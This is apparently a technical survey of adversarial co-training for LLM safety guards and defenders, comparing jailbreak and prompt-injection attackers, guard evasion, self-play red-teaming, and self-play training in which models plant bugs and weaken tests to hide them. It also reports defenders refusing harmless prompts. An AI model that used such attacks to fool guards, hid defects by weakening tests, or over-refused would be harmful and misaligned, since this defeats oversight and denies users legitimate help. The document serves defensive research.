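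| Test | DuoGuard (0.5 billion parameters) | LlamaGuard3 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 82.3 | 88.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.8 | 79.0 |
| ToxicChat | 70.1 | 54.0 |
| BeaverTails | 86.1 | 70.1 |
| RTP-LX | 91.7 | 48.5 |
| XSafety | 48.5 | 40.5 |
| Average | 74.9 | 63.4 |

DuoGuard's seed data included the training portions of ToxicChat and BeaverTails, so it was trained on examples that reflect those datasets' style and criteria for harm. LlamaGuard3 did better than DuoGuard on XSTest, which tests for false alarms on harmless prompts that look dangerous.

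Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CHILLGuard*, adapted the method to Chinese. Their first round also uses an untrained generator, but the prompts it adds to the training set aren't limited to those the classifier got wrong. In later rounds, the generator can learn to prefer a poorly rated prompt that fools the classifier over a well-rated one that doesn't, which increases the risk of rewarding mislabelled text. Their largest guard scored 89.8 on their own test set, against about 77.4 for the best competitor. The training and test sets came from the same pipeline and used the same 31 categories of harm, based on Chinese regulations, which gave the guard an advantage separate from any benefit of the generated attacks.

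### Why the loop should settle down

Deng and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, their two models converge to an equilibrium. The generator tries to raise the following quantity and the classifier tries to lower it:

V = average of −log p(correct label | generated prompt) − β × (distance of the generator from its original version)

Here p is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the generator hasn't changed, and β sets the size of the penalty for changing the generator.

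For a fixed classifier, V is concave in the generator's probabilities, because the first term is linear in them and the divergence is convex. For a fixed generator, V is convex in the classifier's probabilities, because −log is convex. Von Neumann's minimax theorem therefore guarantees a Nash equilibrium.

To show that training reaches this point, the proof works out each side's best reply to the other. The generator's best reply is to give each prompt a probability proportional to

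(its original probability) × (1 / p)^(1/β)

Suppose the original generator was equally likely to write two prompts, and the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for the first and 0.3 for the second. With β = 1, the generator now writes the second prompt 75% of the time. With β = 10 it writes the second 53% of the time, and with β = 0.01 practically always.

The classifier's best strategy against a given generator is to score each prompt by the share of that prompt's copies that came from harmful seeds. Like the optimal GAN discriminator's score, this score depends only on what the current generator produces, so the equilibrium does not determine how the classifier scores attacks that the generator never writes.

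If both replies change only slightly when the opponent changes, repeating them brings the two models steadily closer to a single fixed point. The proof assumes that

- the number of possible prompts is finite;
- the classifier never gives either label a probability below some minimum γ;
- the generator never gives any possible prompt a probability below some minimum α;
- each side finds its exact best reply in every round.

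It also requires β to be large enough that

4 / (α × δ × β × γ^(1 + 1/β)) < 1

where δ is a lower bound on the sum that makes the generator's probabilities add up to 1.

This condition is much stricter than it looks. With two labels, γ is at most 1/2, and with N possible prompts, α is at most 1/N. The left side is then at least 8N/β, so β has to exceed 8N. If only 1,000 prompts were possible, β would have to be above 8,000, and the generator in the example would write the harder prompt 50.003% of the time. The guarantee therefore covers only a generator that has hardly learned to attack. Deng and colleagues set β to 0.01 in their experiments, so the theorem doesn't show that their system will converge. It may still do so, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

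### An attacker that learns from its failures

A web agent is a model that browses and acts on websites for a user, and any page it reads could contain a prompt injection. In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained guard models with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters to detect these attacks. Each guard runs alongside the agent and reads the user's task, the page's text and a screenshot.

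The guard's training had three stages. The first used 177,585 examples built on 709 web addresses and 10 imitation platforms, such as email and social media sites. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, wrote injections for pop-ups, banners, comments, messages and other parts of a page. It also wrote harmless text for the same places, so the guard couldn't succeed by flagging every page with inserted text. The second stage used attacks that also included text addressed to the guard, meant to persuade it that the page was safe.

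The third stage used Gemini 3 Flash as an adaptive attacker. For each page, it wrote an injection with a given aim, and a second copy of Gemini checked that the text was an attack and could plausibly mislead an agent. If the guard caught the injection, the attacker received the guard's reasoning and tried again, up to five times. The attacker also kept notes on what had worked elsewhere on the same site. The researchers then trained the guard on the successful attacks and harmless pages, and repeated the cycle three times. The attacker's weights never changed, unlike those of OpenAI's GPT-Red, so any improvement came from its notes and the guard's feedback.

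The following results for the smaller guard show what the later stages added. Recall is the share of attacks that the guard catches.

| Training completed | Recall on ordinary attacks | Recall on attacks that also target the guard | Adaptive attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 98.8% | 62–89% | not tested |
| First and second stages | 99.3% | 100% | 28.8% |
| All three stages | 99.6% | 100% | 5.6% |

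The adaptive stage seems to have barely improved detection of ordinary attacks. But when an attacker had ten tries at each page, on websites that the guard hadn't seen in training, it cut the attacker's success rate by four-fifths. Against the larger guard, the rate fell from 21.9% to 3.1%. Testing on a fixed set of attacks can evidently miss most of the benefit of co-training, because a guard that already catches 99% of them has little room to improve.

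The test partly meets the standard that Tsingenopoulos and colleagues set for malware detectors, since the attacker could adapt to the finished guard. But the attacker was the same model, following the same procedure, as in training. Cao and colleagues also didn't train a comparison guard on as many extra attacks from an attacker without feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from the additional examples.

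The second stage gives clearer evidence that what the guard learns carries over to different attacks. The guard trained on a few plain assertions that a page was safe. The test attacks instead imitated the format of the guard's own verdicts, and the guard caught all of them.

The guard became robust while raising few false alarms. Cao and colleagues ran it alongside three web agents on 802 harmless tasks, and it wrongly flagged between 0.2% and 0.4% of the agents' steps on average. An earlier guard, WebAgentGuard, flagged between 5% and 14%, depending on its size and the agent. Such differences matter because each task takes many steps. One agent took 7,605 steps to do the 802 tasks, so a false positive rate of 0.26% means about 20 false alarms. These lowered the share of tasks completed by 0.37 percentage points, or about three tasks.

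Cao and colleagues also tested attacks outside web browsing, using a separate adaptive attack program run by GPT-5.1 on 1,700 question-answering, summarising and coding tasks. It succeeded against three published defences in 46% to 92% of cases, and against the two WARD guards in about 3%. This is stronger evidence of generalisation than the web tests because both the attacker and the type of task were new. However, the comparison included only attacks, and the guards had been trained on web pages, so a guard that flagged any unfamiliar kind of document would have scored just as well.

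One of the guard's failures shows a limit of looking for injected instructions. A user wanted a list of second-hand bicycles, and the attack added a box to the page that offered a ready-made list of invented bicycles. The box didn't tell the agent to do anything, and many legitimate websites have boxes like it. Cao and colleagues expect that a guard strict enough to catch it would raise more false alarms.

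### Whether a stronger attacker makes a better guard

The most direct evidence comes from *Rapid Response* (2024), in which Peng, Michael and colleagues studied how quickly developers can block a new jailbreak after seeing it once or a few times. A language model writes many variations on each observed jailbreak, and the developers train a guard on them. With one example of each jailbreaking strategy, the best method cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on attacks of the same kind and more than 15 on attacks that differed from those observed.

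Peng and colleagues varied which model wrote the variations and how many it wrote, and found that both mattered. A stronger attacker helped, but it was stronger only as a general language model and hadn't been trained to attack. The result supports using a capable general-purpose model to extend a small collection of real attacks.

Sinha and colleagues' generator needed far more real attacks before it clearly helped. The difference may be that a jailbreaking strategy is often a reusable pattern that one example can reveal, whereas the people who tried to fool Sinha and colleagues' classifiers could exploit a different weakness each time.

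Later guards don't settle whether the attacker's strength matters, because their developers didn't vary it while keeping everything else the same. WARD's guards trained only against Gemini 3 Flash, so it is unclear whether a weaker or stronger attacker would have produced a different guard. Deng and colleagues used the examples that had fooled their small classifier to train one three times as large. The larger classifier averaged 76.2 in English, slightly above the small one's 74.9. Examples chosen for one guard's weaknesses can apparently be used to train another, but Deng and colleagues had no large classifier trained without them for comparison.

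In Cao and colleagues' main test, a small guard trained on attacks written by Gemini 3 Flash classified pages more accurately than Gemini itself. The guard, which has 0.8 billion parameters, classified 99.3% of the pages correctly, up from 68.4% before training. Gemini, without further training, scored 96.4%. This was the best score among the general-purpose models they tried, though only slightly ahead of the next best, and Gemini may have benefited from familiarity with its own style. Gemini's ability to write injections was more useful for producing training data than for detecting injections.

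### Transfer between types of attack

A detector trained on one kind of attack will usually encounter others. In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate detector on each of six types of prompt injection and tested every detector on all six. In all four settings, each with its own task and instructions, every detector separated every type of attack perfectly from clean inputs (AUROC 1.000).

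These detectors don't read the text of an attack. They read the attention of the model under attack, which determines how much each part of the input influences what the model does next. Attention comes from many small components called heads. For each head, Qin and colleagues calculate

ρ = (attention on the developer's instructions) / (attention on the instructions + attention on the outside data)

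If a head puts 0.3 of its attention on the instructions and 0.1 on the data, ρ is 0.75. When the data contains an injected instruction, some heads shift attention towards it and their ρ falls. A simple classifier, or probe, combines the ρ values, and for an 8-billion-parameter model it needed only about 10 heads per task.

Perfect transfer is less surprising given that the six types were fixed templates, each of which placed an instruction inside text that the model should have treated as data. The wording differed, but the probe measured an effect common to all six. A probe trained on a mixture of the types gave better-calibrated probabilities but couldn't rank the inputs any better. About 100 training examples were enough for near-perfect detection, so a trained attacker could have added almost nothing in this setting.

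Guards that read only text were less consistent. PromptGuard, a small text classifier from Meta, had an AUROC of 0.999 when the task was reading comprehension and 0.773 when it was sentiment analysis. An earlier detector that also used attention did as well as the new probes, which suggests that measuring attention mattered more than the training.

Qin and colleagues also separate detecting an injection from predicting whether it will work. In one test with the weakest set of instructions, 322 of 500 injections failed to mislead the model, so blocking them stopped the user's legitimate task without improving safety. The full system therefore adds a second probe, which predicts whether the model will obey the injection, and rejects an input only if both probes flag it. On sentiment tasks, this cut the share of failed attacks that were rejected from 100% to between 0% and 12%. The successful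 attacks it let through made up at most 3.8% of all attacks.

The second probe was easier to defeat. When an attack program could see the probes' scores and optimised its text against the second one, the share of attacks that got through and succeeded rose from 0.6% to 24%. Attacks optimised against the first probe never got through. Each test used only 50 attacks, but the results suggest that perfect transfer between ordinary attacks doesn't make a system safe from an attacker that targets its weakest part.

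Transfer was much less consistent in *Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026), which studied Laya, a model that reads a text and chooses one of several named options, such as the department that should handle a complaint. Laya is a defender, not a guard, but the experiment tests held-out attacks with unusual care. Khan and P divided their attacks into families, trained on four and tested on the others. A control model received the same number of extra training examples, none of which contained attacks.

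| Held-out attacks | Attack success, control | Attack success after training on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added sentences | 33% | 3% |
| Altered characters | 25% | 20% |

Training eliminated most of the effect of added sentences meant to steer the model towards a particular option, even when the wording was new. It barely helped against altered characters, which included invisible symbols and look-alike letters, even though one of the four training families consisted of typing errors, look-alike letters and invisible spaces.

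The sentence attacks were worded differently, but they worked largely by mentioning the option the attacker wanted. In the released version of Laya, a command that named no option moved the answer to the attacker's choice only 5% of the time, while a sentence that mentioned the option in passing did so 40% of the time. A model that learns to discount such mentions is therefore protected against many different sentences. Altered characters instead break words into unfamiliar pieces, and the damage grows with the number of pieces, so learning to cope with one kind of alteration may do little against another.

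This improvement did not require a trained attacker. In a separate experiment, Khan and P added 761 examples based on five handwritten sentences. The success rate fell from 36.3% to 3.1% for differently worded commands and from 37.5% to 3.9% for false claims that a reviewer had already confirmed the answer. It stayed at about 35% for held-out character attacks.

The low average success rate also gave little protection against attackers who could try many attacks. After training on the four families, a typical held-out attack succeeded about 5% of the time, but an attacker who could try 34 of them on each text and keep the best one succeeded 58% of the time.

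Khan and P also built a detector that uses no attack training. It removes the names of the options from the text and measures how much Laya's answer changes. A large change suggests that a mention of an option decided the answer, rather than the rest of the text. The detector had an AUROC of 0.95 on held-out sentence attacks and 0.46, slightly worse than chance, on character attacks, so its strengths and weaknesses were much like those of attack training. Khan and P set its threshold to give a 5% false positive rate on familiar kinds of text, but the rate rose to between 8% and 18% on a new set of options and on other languages. A guard's false positive rate may likewise need rechecking whenever the guard is put to a new use.

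## Language models trained as attacker and defender at once

DuoGuard's classifier and the generator that attacks it have separate weights, so the classifier learns from the generator only through training data. A language model can instead play both roles with one set of weights, depending on its instructions. If practice at attacking gives a network knowledge it can use in defence, the benefit should appear in such a model.

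### One model, two roles

The best-documented example is Self-RedTeam, the method that Liu and colleagues developed. It starts from 26,000 plain prompts, called seeds, half of them harmful and half harmless. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The model receives a seed and instructions to rewrite it. It has to disguise a harmful seed without changing what it asks for, and to make a harmless seed look dangerous while keeping it harmless.
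2. The same model receives the rewritten prompt as if from a user, and replies. It doesn't see the private reasoning it wrote as the attacker.
3. WildGuard, a separate classifier with 7 billion parameters, judges whether the rewritten prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.
4. Both roles receive rewards based on these judgements, and one update changes the shared weights.

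Half of the seeds skip the first step and go to the defender unchanged.

The defender gains points for a harmless reply and loses them for a harmful one. It also gains points for refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones, and loses points for doing the opposite. The attacker's scores are the reverse of the defender's, so it can gain points either by drawing out a harmful answer or by getting a harmless prompt refused. The attacker also earns a reward for keeping harmful seeds harmful and harmless seeds harmless.

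Opposing rewards make a single network harder to train. If the defender were winning most rounds, pooling the rewards for both roles would make nearly every attack look worse than nearly every reply. Training would then make all attacks less likely, including the good ones. Liu and colleagues therefore compare each reward only with others for the same role, which they found critical for training one model in both roles.

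They say they used one network to save the memory a second model would need, and to study whether a model can find and correct its own blind spots. Neither reason depends on skill at attacking carrying over to defending.

### What the equilibrium theorem promises

Liu and colleagues support the method with a theorem that, at a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe reply to every possible prompt. The theorem applies to the simplified game that La Malfa and colleagues analysed, in which an unsafe reply scores −1 for the defender and a refusal scores zero.

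The proof is by contradiction. If some prompt drew an unsafe reply at equilibrium, the attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender to −1, the lowest possible score. The defender's equilibrium score must therefore already be −1. But the defender could score zero by refusing everything, so the two were not at equilibrium.

This guarantee covers even prompts that the attacker never sends, because the attacker could switch to them. The optimal discriminator of a GAN has no such guarantee. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium, and a real attacker may fail to find the prompts that would expose a weakness. "Safe" also means only that the reward model rates the reply as safe. A defender that refuses everything also satisfies the theorem, and this is the useless equilibrium that La Malfa and colleagues described.

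The proof does not depend on shared weights, so it applies equally to two separate networks. It arguably fits them better, because the attacker has to stay unchanged when the defender switches to refusing everything, and an update to shared weights can alter both roles.

### Self-play compared with defender-only training

The clearest results come from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which had already received ordinary safety training. Liu and colleagues trained one copy only as a defender and another as both attacker and defender. Both copies became much worse at chatting, so the researchers repeated both runs with ordinary conversations mixed in. The figures here are for disguised prompts from WildGuardTest and WildJailbreak, two collections of test prompts.

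| Further training | Harmful answers, WildGuardTest | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts refused | Chat win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 74.2% | 0.8% | 36.9% |
| Defender only | 9.4% | 51.4% | 1.7% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 5.4% | 27.2% | 4.5% | 21.0% |
| Defender only, with conversations | 12.2% | 50.5% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, with conversations | 8.0% | 37.2% | 3.1% | 38.1% |

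In both pairs, the self-play model gave fewer harmful answers. But it also had 50% more training samples and a supply of newly written attacks. The description of the training data also implies that the defender-only model trained on the plain seeds and never saw a disguised prompt, while the tests measured how both models handled disguised prompts.

The two models performed almost equally on plain harmful requests. Both gave harmful answers to 0.5% of the plain prompts in HarmBench, another standard collection. On WildGuardTest's plain prompts, the rates were 0.6% for defender-only training and 0.1% for self-play. Rates this low left little room for improvement, but the pattern is what one would expect if self-play helped by giving the model practice with disguised requests.

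In the smaller 7-billion-parameter Qwen, self-play's advantage over defender-only training depended heavily on whether the training included conversations. Without them, the model gave harmful answers to 17.4% of disguised WildGuardTest prompts after defender-only training and 8.3% after self-play, a wider gap than the larger model's. With conversations included, the rates were 20.2% and 17.9%, and self-play did slightly worse than defender-only training on HarmBench's jailbreaks, at 16.1% compared with 15.9%.

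Liu and colleagues also trained a model only as an attacker, against a fixed defender. They report how varied and successful its attacks were, but none of their safety tables includes its scores as a defender. Those scores would have been the most direct test of whether learning to attack improves defence.

There is some evidence that behaviour carries over from the defender's role to the attacker's, but it doesn't show whether learning to attack improves defence. During self-play, Llama-3.1-8B refused to write 25% of the attacks that its instructions called for, while the Qwen models refused at most 0.11%. A version of Llama with its safety training removed refused 7%. Liu and colleagues attribute Llama's refusals to its existing tendency to refuse too much, which "leaked" into the attacker's role through the shared weights.

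### Splitting the roles between two models

A better test would keep the self-play game and change only whether the players share weights. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, come close to this with a method called Safety Self-Play. One model turns each of 5,000 harmful requests into a jailbreak and then answers it. A language model acting as judge gives the answer a score from 1 (a safe refusal or redirection) to 5 (complete compliance), and the rewards are

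attacker's reward = (score − 1) / 4

defender's reward = (5 − score) / 4

An answer that scores 4 earns the attacker 0.75 and the defender 0.25.

The system also keeps a pool of past failures. If the defender's reward falls below 0.5, the jailbreak goes into the pool, and if the attacker's does, the original request goes in. Later rounds replay the items with the highest priority:

priority = (1 − latest reward) + √2 × √(ln N / (n + 1))

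Here N is the number of items in the pool and n is the number of times the item has been replayed. In a pool of 80, an item with a reward of 0.2 has a priority of about 3.8 before its first replay and 1.7 after nine replays. An item leaves the pool once its reward reaches 0.5. The replay pool is a remedy for forgetting, which leaves a GAN discriminator weak against fakes from earlier in training.

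In one experiment Wang and colleagues gave the attacker and defender separate models but still trained them against each other. These are the average attack success rates over six jailbreaking methods:

| Base model | No defence | Two models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 68.4% | 5.9% | 2.1% |
| Mistral3-8B | 74.9% | 8.0% | 5.3% |
| Vicuna-7B | 81.3% | 11.3% | 5.7% or 6.5% |

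The shared model did better in all 24 combinations of base model and attack. This is the best available evidence that sharing weights helps a defender.

Wang and colleagues ran each experiment three times and mention a significance test, but they don't report how much the results varied between runs. They also don't say how they matched the amount of training. If each role received the same number of updates in both versions, the shared network received twice as many as a defender with its own weights. They don't name the judge, and they used the same scoring method for training and testing, so a defender could have learned replies that suit this judge in particular. The table gives two averages for Vicuna because the result for one attack is 5.1% in the main comparison and 10.1% in the experiment on splitting. The shared model does better with either figure.

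More seriously, this experiment measured only harmful answers. Training used no harmless requests, so the rewards did not discourage the defender from refusing them. If the shared model simply refused more requests of every kind, it would have produced the same results. In a separate test, the shared Qwen defender refused 25.3% of safe prompts, while four other defences refused 29.6% to 36.2%. But Wang and colleagues don't report this figure for the split version or the original model.

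Even if the results are taken at face value, most of the improvement did not require a shared model. For Qwen, training two separate models cut attack success by 71 points, and using one shared model instead cut it by another 4. That was about two-thirds of the remaining attack success, so it would matter to a developer. But removing the pool of past failures raised the shared Qwen model's average attack success to 5.1%, nearly as large an increase as going back to separate models.

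The shared model was still a strong attacker when training ended. Its jailbreaks succeeded on 84.5% of HarmBench's requests against Qwen3-8B, 59.0% against GPT-4o and 31.5% against Claude 3.5, compared with 83.0%, 57.5% and 32.0% for Jailbreak-R1, a specialised attacker. La Malfa and colleagues had argued that a network trained for both roles ends up mediocre at each, and this one evidently did not. But a network can have both skills without either having helped the other, and Wang and colleagues don't report how well the model attacked before training.

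A developer who releases a model trained in both roles also releases an attacker. Liu and colleagues suggest instructing the model to refuse requests that resemble its attack training, monitoring it with a safety classifier, and restricting downloads. With GPT-Red, OpenAI avoided this problem by keeping the attacker in a separate model.

### The case for keeping them apart

A team at Meta argues in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that the attacker and defender should not share weights. Its method, AdvGame, trains them as two networks. The team says a shared network mixes up two objectives, lets each role's updates disturb the other, and narrows the search for attacks. It also argues that a network able to write harmful attacks with the right prompt is bound to be unsafe as a defender. This last point concerns misuse of the finished model, and a model open to such misuse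 could still be very good at recognising other people's attacks.

Separate networks are also more practical because the attacker and defender can start from different versions of a model, which isn't possible with a single network. The safety-trained Llama refuses to write attacks, so the Meta team could use a version with its refusals removed as the attacker and train the ordinary version as the defender.

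The team compared AdvGame with Self-RedTeam on Qwen2.5-7B. PAIR and GCG are attack programs that adapt to the model under test. AdvGame's attacker had ten tries at each request.

| Source of the attacks | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
| DAN (jailbreaks collected online) | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% |
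| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| AdvGame's attacker | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% |

AdvGame does much better than Self-RedTeam on everything except GCG, which produces unreadable strings of characters that neither method trains against. The last row favours AdvGame's defender, which had trained against that attacker. The team didn't test Self-RedTeam's attacker against AdvGame's defender, but the results were similar with PAIR, which wasn't used to train either model. On Llama the results were less one-sided. AdvGame was worse than Self-RedTeam on DAN (42.0% against 32.3%), and it answered only 69.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, down from 98.8% for the original model.

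The choice of judge affects these figures. Liu and colleagues reported that self-play cut attack success on DAN from 39.0% to 22.2% for the same Qwen model. The Meta team tested a copy that Liu and colleagues supplied, using GPT-4o as the judge, and found no change.

More important, the two methods differ in much besides their weights:

| | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | One | Two |
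| Attacker's goal | The opposite of the defender's | To get harmful requests answered and harmless ones deflected |
| Ideal reply to a harmful request | A refusal | Safe information on a nearby topic |
| Judge (Qwen experiments) | A 7-billion-parameter classifier that labels single replies | A 32-billion-parameter language model that compares pairs |
| Source of training text | The current model | A slowly changing average of recent versions |
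| Hardware | 4 GPUs for 2 to 4 hours | 16 GPUs for up to 48 hours |

AdvGame deliberately changes the attacker's goal to making a harmful request look harmless, or a harmless one look harmful. If the attacker won whenever the defender lost, it could succeed by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good answer nor a good way to avoid answering.

The Meta team's experiments suggest that the training procedure matters more than giving the attacker and defender separate weights. When the team generated training text with the current models instead of the averaged ones, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks against AdvGame rose from 8.5% to 49.5%, and that of HarmBench attacks rose from 4.7% to 19.9%. Both of these higher rates are worse than Self-RedTeam's, although AdvGame's attacker and defender still had separate weights. Replacing paired comparisons with individual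 scores raised the original rates to 30.8% and 14.1%.

A variant called AdvGame-GRPO comes closest to isolating the effect of giving the attacker and defender separate networks. Like Self-RedTeam, it learns from individual scores, so the two methods differ mainly in whether the networks are separate and in the attacker's goal. On Qwen, its lead over Self-RedTeam was much smaller (14.9% against 16.8% on HarmBench and 22.3% against 41.1% on WildJailbreak), and it gave more harmful answers to HarmBench's plain requests (8.4% against 3.8%). With Llama it was extremely safe, but it also refused more than half of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. AdvGame therefore shows that a defender can be robust without sharing weights with the attacker, but not that sharing weights makes a defender less robust.

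### What the extra attacks contribute

The Meta team also tried AdvGame with an attacker that learned the required output format but never learned to jailbreak. It still wrote new prompts for the defender to train on. The resulting defender gave harmful answers to 5.1% of HarmBench's attacks, compared with 4.7% for a defender trained against an attacker that did learn to jailbreak and 31.6% for the original model. On WildJailbreak, the rates were 16.6%, 8.5% and 69.6%, respectively.

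Here the defender gained most of its robustness from training on an unskilled attacker's output, even though the two didn't share weights. The attacker's learning added a smaller benefit, mostly on WildJailbreak and DAN. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' two models performing almost equally on plain requests. Exposure to newly disguised prompts is therefore the best explanation for Self-RedTeam's advantage too.

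The additional training samples may have contributed to that advantage, but more training on similar prompts would probably not have helped the defender-only model much, because it quickly became almost perfectly harmless on its own training prompts. Shared knowledge could also explain the advantage, but the evidence for it is almost entirely Wang and colleagues' 4-point difference.

That difference looks fragile beside the variation between runs in AdvGRPO, a Microsoft method from *Learning to Attack and Defend*. AdvGRPO keeps the attacker and defender separate and updates them in turn, switching every ten steps. The Microsoft team repeated each experiment from three random starting points and reported the average and standard deviation of the attack success rate:

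| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.9% ± 1.2 | 21.8% ± 5.4 | 22.9% ± 5.8 |
| Switching at every step | 6.0% ± 1.8 | 22.9% ± 6.6 | 28.2% ± 5.9 |
| Simpler way of combining rewards | 5.9% ± 5.0 | 30.4% ± 14.9 | 27.3% ± 4.3 |
| Attacker not trained beforehand | 7.1% ± 1.5 | 32.1% ± 16.9 | 29.4% ± 6.0 |

The full method has the best average on every test, but with three runs and spreads this wide, several of the differences could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues used other tests, so their results may have varied less, but there is no way to tell without their spreads.

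The last row is relevant to how skilled the attacker needs to be. The Microsoft team found that if both models start untrained, the defender quickly dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Once every attack fails, the rewards no longer distinguish better replies from worse ones. Training the attacker first avoids this. AdvGame still did well with an unskilled attacker, perhaps because its judge compares pairs of replies and can rank one higher even when both are safe.

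AdvGRPO's attacker still settled on a narrow set of framings, and the team suggests this is why its defender did less well against DAN. The team didn't test a version with shared weights. It compared its defender with Self-RedTeam's and AdvGame's, but took their results from the AdvGame paper, where the evaluation was different. The untrained Qwen model scored 18.8% on HarmBench in Microsoft's tests and 31.6% in Meta's, so small differences between the three methods mean little.

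### A safe reply is not a detection

All of these teams scored how their defenders replied to prompts, not whether the defenders could label a prompt as an attack. But a refusal implies a label, and WildJailbreak contains both harmful and harmless disguised prompts. The replies therefore give a rough idea of how well each defender tells the two apart, if every harmful prompt without a harmful answer counts as blocked and every refused harmless prompt counts as a false alarm.

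Each row of the table compares a less cautious defender with a more cautious one. The last column estimates what the less cautious defender would have blocked if it had only become more willing to refuse, until its false alarms matched the other's. The estimate uses the textbook model of two equal bell curves.

| Comparison | Less cautious: blocked (false alarms) | More cautious: blocked (false alarms) | Less cautious, at matched false alarms |
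|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B: defender only, then self-play | 48.6% (1.7%) | 72.8% (4.5%) | 65% |
| The same, with conversations | 49.5% (1.2%) | 62.8% (3.1%) | 65% |
| AdvGRPO: smaller, then larger attacker | 68.3% (4.4%) | 78.8% (11.2%) | 83% |
| Self-RedTeam, then AdvGame-GRPO | 58.9% (1.6%) | 77.7% (6.4%) | 80% |
| Self-RedTeam, then full AdvGame | 58.9% (1.6%) | 91.5% (5.6%) | 78% |

A moved threshold would account for about two-thirds of self-play's advantage in the first row and all of it in the second. In the third row, the AdvGRPO defender trained against the 14-billion-parameter attacker also refused far more harmless prompts, which casts doubt on the apparent benefit of a stronger attacker, at least on this test. Only the full version of AdvGame blocks clearly more than a moved threshold would explain.

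These estimates are rough because a few prompts can shift them noticeably at such low false alarm rates, and because the scores behind a model's refusals need not follow bell curves. A model can also avoid a harmful answer without refusing. Still, the estimates suggest that self-play, as Liu and colleagues ran it, increased the model's caution more than its ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

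AdvGame's training may come closer to teaching detection. Its judge is told whether the original seed was harmful, but the defender receives only the rewritten prompt. To earn its reward consistently, the defender has to infer from that prompt whether the seed was harmful. Self-RedTeam's defender has a similar task, but its labels come from WildGuard, which classifies the same disguised prompt. If the disguise causes WildGuard to misclassify the prompt, the defender's reward for refusing or answering is based on the wrong label.

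A model can reply safely without detecting an attack, as it did in one exchange that Liu and colleagues published. Playing the attacker, the model asked for a phishing scheme aimed at people who had lost their jobs. Playing the defender, it reasoned privately about whether a job offer was suspicious, decided that it was probably a scam, and replied with advice on how to avoid one. Liu and colleagues present this as an example of safety reasoning, but the defender had mistaken a request for help with fraud for a question from a possible victim.

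## Models trained to insert software bugs and to fix them

The results of jailbreak defence experiments depend heavily on the judge, as the conflicting results for Self-RedTeam showed. Experiments with software bugs largely avoid this problem because they can be scored with tests instead of a language model. A planted bug counts if it makes passing tests fail, and a repair counts if the tests pass again. A repair can pass the tests and still be wrong, but a fixer can't raise its score by being cautious, as a chat model can by refusing more prompts.

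### One model that breaks and repairs

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Meta to insert bugs and repair them with the same weights. The model starts with a real software project and no information about how to test it. Each round has five steps:

1. As the inserter, the model works out how to run the project's tests. It then plants a bug by deleting pieces of code or undoing past changes, and removes or weakens some tests to hide it.
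2. A program checks the bug by running the tests. They must pass on the original code, a minimum number must fail once the bug is in place, and the weakened tests must hide some of those failures. The program also restores the changed files one at a time, and rejects the bug if restoring any one of them fixes nothing.
3. As the fixer, the same model receives the broken project and a patch showing the original tests that the inserter removed or weakened, which its repair has to pass. The project's history is gone, so the model can't look up the original code.
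4. The fixer makes several separate attempts at a repair, typically eight. The program puts the original tests back and runs them on each attempt. Failed repairs can become new bugs for the fixer to solve.
5. Both roles receive rewards, and training updates the shared weights.

The fixer earns 1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise. The inserter's reward depends on s, the share of repair attempts that succeed:

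- −1 if the bug fails the checks in step 2;
- −0.8 if all the attempts succeed or none does;
- 1 − 1.8s in all other cases.

The inserter earns 0.775 for a bug that the fixer repairs in one of eight attempts, and 0.1 for a bug that it repairs in four. The inserter's average reward is highest when the fixer has around a 20% chance of repairing the bug on each attempt. Much harder bugs are too likely to go unrepaired. If the chance is 5%, all eight attempts will fail about two times in three, and the inserter will lose 0.8.

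Self-play raised the model's success rate by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, two collections of real software problems. Throughout training, it scored higher than a model trained on problem descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. The benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language and the self-play training did not, so the model's repair skill carried over to a new form of the task.

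### Whether inserting bugs teaches repair

Wei and colleagues also trained one copy of the model only to insert bugs and another only to repair them, then tested both on the two benchmarks' 1,231 problems. Self-play did best and repair-only training did less well. Insertion-only training made the model worse at repair.

Liu and colleagues' jailbreak study didn't report an equivalent test. If learning to insert bugs also taught a model to repair them, the insertion-only copy should have improved at repair, but it didn't. To insert bugs, a model has to learn which code a test depends on and how to break that code without crashing the whole project, which seems useful for fixing bugs too. Training on one task can erode a model's other abilities, so some of this knowledge may have carried over without making up for the loss. Even so, practice at inserting bugs clearly could not replace practice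 at repairing them.

The repair-only result is harder to interpret because that copy differed from the self-play model in two ways. Both started from the same model, but the repair-only copy never practiced inserting bugs. It also trained on a fixed collection of valid, fixable bugs from early self-play runs, with duplicates removed, while the self-play model kept generating new bugs as it improved. Wei and colleagues credit both the changing supply of bugs and what the model learns by inserting them, but their experiment can't separate the two. A better control would train a second model only on repair, giving it each bug that a self-play run produced, in the same order. Any remaining advantage for self-play would then have to come from practice at inserting bugs.

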